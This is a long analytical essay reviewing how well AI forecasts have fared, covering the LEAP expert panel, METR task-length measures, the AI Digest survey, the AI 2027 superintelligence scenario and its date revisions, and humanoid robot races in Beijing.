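Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's post summarizing the fifth wave left out important nuance about when superforecasters expect AI to beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the scenario question shows that the full reports are worth reading as well as the announcements.

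### AGI around 2050

The median expert's AGI date of 2050 comes from the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts and superforecasters both thought this 80% likely. Unlike the answers to the scenario question, this figure is a real probability, because panelists were asked how likely a majority was.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the same assumption, the superforecasters' median date was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century lowers these figures to 20% and 60%. The adjusted chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

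This is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 even though HLMI includes physical work and the panel's AGI does not. One likely reason is that the panel's question refers to "every primarily non-physical occupation", and in the AI Impacts surveys, questions about occupations also produced much later dates than questions about tasks. AI Impacts also averages its respondents' curves, which gives confident optimists more influence than taking a median does. The panel's AGI also has to be commercially available, and half the panel has to accept that it exists, which could take years of argument.

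The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first about how important AI will have been to society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The change is real but small, with 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one. The superforecasters rose more than the experts, but they had started lower and ended up closer to the experts' view, so it isn't clear that they had learned more in the nine months in between. The institute will never score this question, because no measurement could settle whether AI mattered more than electricity.

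### Risks and benefits

Later waves covered the dangers and benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth, in which panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The experts put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The tournament's AI experts had given almost the same figure for 2030 but 5% for 2050. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, and the institute gives less weight to people with ties to effective altruism, so the lower 2050 figure may reflect the makeup of the panel more than any change in experts' views.

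The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, returned to the scenarios, but this time panelists forecast what would follow if each one came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy, now 79, is 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. The experts expect average life satisfaction around the world to barely change in either case.

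If AI progress is rapid, the panelists expect advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. That is modest for a world in which AI has been doing years of research in weeks since 2030. The panelists may expect bottlenecks elsewhere to limit growth. One wrote in the first wave that speeding up most of an economy makes the remaining bottlenecks more harmful, as a blocked Suez Canal does more damage when there is more shipping. Or they may have found the scenario too strange to imagine in detail, and adjusted today's growth rate upwards.

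### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven mathematical problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September of that year the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. The table gives the experts' answers from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

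| Deadline | Most cautious quarter of experts | Median expert | Most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more |
| End of 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
| End of 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

Just over fourteen months after the questionnaire closed, AI had solved or helped to solve two of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved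 math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day.

The median expert was therefore far too cautious about the mathematics. A reasonable 20% forecast can still fail, but two of these problems were solved within about two months, and hundreds of less famous ones have been solved since September, so this probably wasn't a single lucky breakthrough.

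The cautious experts' written reasons show where they went wrong. Many thought that today's language models could only apply known techniques and that a solution would need an entirely new AI design. Others relied on the past rate of one solution in 25 years, which was a poor guide once AI could do mathematics too. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

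Confident experts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, probably within a year and a half. That problem, Navier–Stokes, was solved within a couple of months of his date, but not by DeepMind. Cautious experts had tended to dismiss such statements from companies. They had some reason to, since company leaders had also made predictions about unemployment and self-driving cars that looked much less sound, but in this case the company had useful knowledge.

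#### How the question will resolve

The forecast has not resolved and may still resolve as "no" for 2027. The rules require credible reports from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

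Alpöge's proof should meet the condition about AI's help. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI. It takes a different route, so even if it is right, it wouldn't show that people could have produced Claude's part of Alpöge's proof.

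The report from the Clay institute is the harder condition to meet. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that two years pass after a solution's publication and that mathematicians generally accept it. Alpöge has released a four-page note and the Lean code but not yet a full written proof. A journal would probably have to publish that proof by the end of 2028 for the institute to award the prize by the end of 2030. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the result historic, but the institute hasn't decided whether its rules, which it wrote before such AI existed, allow it to pay. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has moved the hypothesis from its unsolved problems to its "active" ones, but this needs confirmation because the article credits the proof to the wrong mathematician.

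The panel's rules require a report of a solution, not an award, so a public statement from the Clay institute should be enough. Many cautious panelists read the rules differently and gave low chances for 2027 and 2030 because they thought the two-year wait made those dates almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Some of the 10% forecasts therefore reflected doubts about AI solving the problem in time, while others reflected the wait, and nobody can separate them now. The forecasts' scores could also depend on how a committee reads one sentence of the rules. A 10% forecast for 2027 gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.81 if the question resolves as "yes" and 0.01 if it resolves as "no".

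Other forecasters were also surprised. In August 2025 the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was August 2035. Only 18 people had answered, and the question is stricter than the panel's because the AI has to work independently and a journal has to publish the proof. They still gave this harder event a 27% chance before 2030, more than the panel's median expert gave the easier one. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

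### The task-length forecast

The panel's forecast for software tasks also looks too low. Before the eighth wave closed, Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours at 80% success on METR's test, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public.

A simple extrapolation would have given a higher forecast than the experts' 3.4 hours. METR's best-known chart shows that the length of task leading models can complete with 50% success has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, April's record of 1.5 hours at 80% success would grow to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast implied a doubling every seven months.

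Their longer-term forecast implied a much sharper slowdown. The median expert expected 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes less than 1.25 doublings, so the experts' two forecasts imply that each doubling after 2026 would take well over two years. Some may have been thinking of tasks much longer than eight hours. If not, they expected progress to slow abruptly, and the figures don't show why.

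METR has since changed its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Developers have released stronger models since May, so AI has almost certainly passed 3.4 hours on the old tasks. But a result on the new tasks isn't strictly comparable with what the panel forecast, and the institute may have to decide which version of the tests counts.

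#### What the task length measures

METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. A simple curve of this kind is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, T is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

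In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complained that most of the excitement about Mythos concerned its result at 50% success, which was about 16 hours. He pointed out that 50% is a low standard, that the result applies only to software, and that there were no figures for 95% or 99%. The curve gives a rough estimate for 95%. With T at 16 hours and 80% success at 3.1 hours, b is about 0.85, and success reaches 95% only for tasks of about half an hour or less. An employer who needs 95% reliability would therefore find Mythos much less capable than the 16-hour figure suggests.

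Even that estimate is uncertain, because the simple curve fits short tasks badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from 1.5 to 3.1 hours was in the harder range, so it was probably a real improvement.

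Progress on these tests may still exaggerate progress at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the tests favour tasks a computer can mark automatically, and that real jobs are messier. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal work, where the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. METR's new tests support part of his argument. Models designed evaluations of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

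The panel's definition of AGI requires this kind of judgement because it includes occupations where nobody can quickly check the answer. The experts' forecasts for programming and mathematics could therefore be years too late even if their forecasts for AGI are roughly right.

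## Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon: the AI Digest survey and AI 2027

Some forecasters, many of whom work on AI safety, think that the LEAP panel's median AGI date of 2050 is decades too late. They expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and then improve itself much faster than people could. Two of their forecasts are now old enough to check in part: the AI Digest survey about AI progress in 2025, and AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the next few years.

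### The AI Digest survey

Around the beginning of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through X and its newsletter, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. About 73% of all respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it.

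Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. It isn't clear whether they were thinking about robots, because the survey used AI Impacts' definition, which covers every task, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the question as covering every cognitive task.

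| Subject | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
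| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though the one for FrontierMath was partly lucky. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

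Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so people had a fair idea of how uncertain they were. For revenue, only 58% did.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. It was too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting value. The companies' true annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which is still too low because revenue grew 4.8 times. The forecast for public concern was too high by a factor of three, perhaps because people who follow AI closely overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

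The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The outcomes also depended on OpenAI's decisions, and the company removed a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

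AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have since run a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts are for the whole of 2026, so nobody can score them properly until January 2027.

### Why short and long timelines scored alike

The AI Futures Project says that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" indicate that AI is on course for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. The qualifier is needed because, according to Epoch AI, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, with average scores of 0.059 and −0.014, where higher is better. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

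People with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench, where AI scored above the median forecast, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored below. Across the five benchmarks, these effects roughly cancelled out.

The two groups' timelines also weren't very far apart. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the group with "longer" timelines expected it in the 2030s. Someone who expects HLMI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2033 have little reason to disagree about 2025. The survey is therefore little help in judging whether 2030 is a better guess than the LEAP panel's 2050.

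People who expect AGI at very different dates may still agree about benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize. When they compared views, Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil expected it to take several decades. They differed crucially on how strongly high benchmark scores indicate progress towards AGI, and another year of high scores won't settle that question. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are good evidence against his claim about usefulness.

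Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey. They are clearly skilled at forecasting twelve months ahead. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress, on SWE-bench Verified in one case and RE-Bench in the other two.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until it has a superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, in which he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and restrictions on chip exports. Scott Alexander, who graded the AI Impacts milestones, rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style. Lifland is also one of the five authors. The team held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how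 events might unfold, and took comments from more than 100 people.

The key quantity is a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it. The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
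|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code well, if people manage it carefully | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best research engineers, and choose experiments as well as one of the company's weaker scientists | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do all coding better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | 4 |
| Autumn 2027 | Do research at a superhuman level, with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed | Years of progress in weeks |
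| End of 2027 | Outperform every human at every task | – |

In AI 2027, progress is fast in 2027 because each system helps to build a better one. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this year-long transition roughly their median guess, but thought it could be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

One objection is that AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same computers would spend most of their time waiting. AI 2027 partly accounts for this. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder in March 2027, each working 30 times as fast, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. If half of all AI progress comes from computing power, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, AI as a whole improves only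 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 times as fast.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander replies that smarter researchers make better use of the computers they have, and he cites the past contribution of better algorithms as evidence. This is a good answer to the claim that progress must stop without more chips. It is less convincing about how fast progress would be, because researchers found those algorithms while their computing power was growing enormously. Nobody has yet seen how fast algorithms improve when the number of researchers grows much faster than the number of chips.

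The AI Futures Project has since conceded part of the objection. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) changed their mathematical model to include the time a company needs to retrain its AI with each new algorithm, which made the predicted path to superintelligence somewhat slower.

A high multiplier also doesn't increase what there is to discover. If human researchers would reach the limits of a technique in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days, and then stop. The scenario assumes that superintelligence is possible before such limits are reached. That may be true, but faster research would only show sooner whether it is.

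### From superintelligence to a robot workforce

*AI 2027* then explains how a superintelligence could acquire millions of robot bodies. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain stays in the AI race, and in 2028 the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones where AI can build factories without the usual permits. The superintelligence designs new robots very quickly, so manufacturing is the remaining bottleneck.

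American factories make roughly one million cars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore estimate that converting a tenth of those factories would allow OpenBrain to make about 100,000 robots a month, including vehicles and factory machinery as well as humanoids. In their scenario, output reaches a million a month during 2028. The robots help build more factories, and the robot economy doubles in less than a year.

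The most direct objection comes from a participant in Asterisk magazine's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, who thinks today's humanoids are nowhere near good enough to replace people. Even after engineers have a prototype with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He compares this with Waymo, which still needs years to expand.

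The two sides disagree mainly about how fast production would grow. At a steady million robots a month, reaching 100 million would take more than eight years, which is close to the sceptic's lower figure. If output doubled every year, it would take less than three. Companies would then have to double their supplies of motors, batteries, sensors and electricity every year, and a shortage of one part could hold up production.

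Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and reached a rate of about one bomber an hour in 1944, which shows that industry can change very quickly when a government wants it to. But Willow Run took three years to reach that rate, in wartime, and it built an aircraft that another company had already designed. The scenario needs a faster conversion for machines that nobody has made before. A superintelligence could plan the work better and avoid many mistakes, but physical steps such as letting concrete set would still take time.

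The case for fast progress is stronger for the robots' skills than for their manufacture. Robots have no equivalent of the huge written record that language models learned from, but people learn physical skills without one. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. If a superintelligence could learn as efficiently as a person, the shortage of data would matter much less, and every robot could use what one had learned. The superintelligence would still have to test its designs on real objects, since simulations are least reliable where things bend, slip and wear out.

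Anyone who finds this argument plausible should make their robot forecast depend on their superintelligence forecast. For example, someone might think superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and that robots able to do most manual work by 2035 are 60% likely if it does and 15% likely if it doesn't. Her overall chance of such robots is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 28.5%, nearly twice the 15% she would give if she ignored the possibility of superintelligence.

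The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, but they provide little evidence about this part of the scenario. The project's model leaves out the automation of hardware research, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Lifland and Halstead use their judgement to correct for this. The model's milestones also cover only mental work.

### How the authors graded the scenario

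Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculate new dates by dividing the scenario's timings by 0.65. In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At the slower pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

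The 65% is an average of very different results. According to the AI Futures Project, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives 75% instead, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

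AI 2027 made several good descriptive predictions for 2025, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, that few people would use them for personal errands, and that programmers would begin to rely on them. The scenario gave OpenBrain, its fictional leading AI company, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but its authors put the real leader's advantage at two months at most.

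The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures not directly connected to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmarks and data centre construction. The measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, had reached only 17% of its predicted level. The project replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but most of them aren't using it to build better AI.

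By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may be because the authors no longer counted the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss. Their biggest error was about public concern. In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027, but a survey the authors used showed no increase in concern. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario placed in mid-2026.

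AI 2027 makes another prediction that comes due within weeks. On its path, by the end of 2026 AI should complete software tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success. In May, Mythos managed tasks of 3.1 hours at that success rate. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. Progress has probably been faster than that recently, but 120 hours is about ten times that projection.

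All these checks are weak evidence about whether the feedback loop that produces superintelligence in AI 2027 will work. The loop starts to dominate only in 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues based their predictions for 2025 and 2026 mainly on extending existing trends. If AI follows the first part of the scenario at 75% of the predicted speed, that shows they extended trends well.

### Revisions in both directions

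When the scenario came out, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later because their forecasts had a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in 2028, 9% in 2029, 8% in 2030, 7% in 2031 and 6% in 2032. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2032, when the total first passes 50%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, his median had moved to 2028.

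The authors have since changed their dates several times. They use three milestones, in increasing order of difficulty:

- An automated coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
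- A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

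AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Gary Marcus had already claimed vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writing that AGI was not coming in 2027.

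Kokotajlo and Lifland were much less certain than this argument over dates suggested. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's years were 2028 and 2165. Ranges this wide are compatible with almost any outcome, but they reflect what the two believed more fairly than the title of their scenario does. Marcus was right that they no longer considered 2027 the central date, but they had not ruled it out.

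The forecast dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in METR's task lengths and the rapid spread of coding agents as reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take a person one year.

The largest change followed a METR report of 5 November on research inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which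 put it five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

When something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement is wrong. The authors mostly blame the model, but the measurement is uncertain too. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which is much less surprising. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Research speed-up also moved oddly, from well behind the scenario in August to five months ahead of it in November, which could reflect a real surge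 or a noisy measure.

Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement supports these dates less than agreement between independent methods would. Some use Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. Users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered such answers very weak evidence.

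Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI falling further behind the scenario on real research tasks. His data and METR's come from different companies and measure different things, so both could be right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks many of the recent revisions were overdue, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His estimate seems more reasonable than suddenly moving a forecast to 2027 because of one report, though it still implies a far earlier date than most experts expect.

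The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In the months before METR's report, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. If the companies slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, it will be very hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

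## Humanoid robots that run: a survey milestone and the Beijing races

One milestone in the AI Impacts surveys requires a machine to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" while "using a bipedal robot body". In April 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran a half-marathon, more than four times that distance, faster than any person ever has. Robots have therefore probably met the milestone, though not in the kind of race many respondents may have pictured.

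### What researchers expected

The wording of the race question hasn't changed since 2016 and doesn't mention autonomy, though all seven tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 do. The one about wiring a house, for example, includes the condition "without more input from humans". Read literally, the race question would allow a person to steer the robot. But AI Impacts introduced the whole list as "AI tasks", so most respondents probably assumed that a remote-controlled robot wouldn't count.

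According to Levermore, respondents in 2016 who were asked for a number of years gave the race a 10% chance of being feasible within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20, which put their median date at 2026. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast, based on 28 people's answers, was almost two years later, in early 2028.

Alexander reports that by 2022 the median date had moved to 2032. The median answer was therefore ten years in both surveys, which fits a pattern he noticed, that respondents tend to give much the same number of years whenever they are asked.

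Respondents in 2023 gave a somewhat earlier date than those in 2022. It was 2033 at the latest, since the race isn't among the six tasks that Grace and colleagues list as more than ten years away. Respondents still considered the race one of the harder tasks, expecting 30 of the 39 to become feasible sooner, including folding laundry and assembling any Lego set.

### The races in Beijing

Beijing's E-Town development area held its first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. Twenty-one robots started and six finished, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). According to iRunFar (2026), the winner, Tiangong Ultra, was the only one to finish within the time limit of 3 hours 10 minutes, and a person nearby was controlling it remotely.

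More than 100 teams entered the second race, on 19 April 2026. Lightning, an autonomous robot from the Chinese phone company Honor, won. Honor said it had been making humanoids for only a year. Mint (2026) reports that another Honor robot finished two minutes sooner under remote control, but that the organisers weighted the results in favour of autonomy. Autonomous robots from Honor also came second and third, in about 51 and 53 minutes, so all three beat the human record.

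| Half-marathon runner | Race | Time | 5 km at the same average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra (remote-controlled) | Beijing, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 38:05 |
| Zhao Haijie, winner of the men's race | Beijing, 2026 | 1:07:47 | 16:04 |
| Jacob Kiplimo, human world record | Lisbon, 2026 | 57:20 | 13:35 |
| Lightning (autonomous) | Beijing, 2026 | 50:26 | 11:57 |
| Second Honor robot (remote-controlled) | Beijing, 2026 | 48:19 | 11:27 |

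Sprinting records followed in August at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. On the first day, one robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds and another ran it in 9.32 two hours later, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that before the 100-metre final, Tiangong Ultra had lowered the time to 8.86 seconds and won the 400 metres in 38.15. Wayde van Niekerk's 400-metre record, from 2016, was 43.03 seconds.

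### Whether robots have met the milestone

The April race was much longer than 5 km, but AI Impacts asked when the task would be feasible, not when a robot would do it. Robots have beaten human records at 100 metres, 400 metres and 21 km, and it would be very odd if they couldn't do the same at 5 km. At its average pace, Lightning would have beaten Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 track time of 12:35 for 5 km by 38 seconds.

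The robot's body also qualifies, even though Lightning has practically no hands and appears to have a laser scanner instead of a head. The question requires only two legs, and entrants had to be "bipedal and humanoid in form", according to *Robot Competes in a Half Marathon — and Wins Against Humans*.

Only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). The winner, Lightning, was one of them, so the other entries don't affect the verdict. Its autonomy was narrow, however. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, compares it to that of an early self-driving car that could keep to its lane. Lightning followed a known route and didn't have to navigate an unfamiliar place, though the survey question doesn't require that.

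Human help is harder to judge. Teams could pick up robots that fell, and Scientific American describes Lightning hitting a barricade, falling and waiting for its handlers to set it upright. Reports disagree about which Honor robot this was. Robophilosophy's *Robot Runners Close In on Human Records* says the remote-controlled one fell and received a time penalty. If the robot that needed help was the winner, a strict judge might disqualify it from the half-marathon. But BGR places the winner's collision near the finish line, and by then it had already run 5 km about four times over.

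The best reason for doubt is that the organisers kept the robots apart from the 12,000 human runners, on a parallel route that the teams had mapped and rehearsed. Support crews followed behind the robots. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) calls it an "all-bot race". Lightning also did not race against the fastest people, since Kiplimo had set his record in Lisbon the month before.

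Rodney Brooks, the roboticist from the 2016 Stanford panel, called the event "a stupid publicity stunt". He told Scientific American that it would be amazing if robots could run safely in a crowd, but that they are nowhere near doing so. He added that human runners don't know where the track is, whereas the robots had a map.

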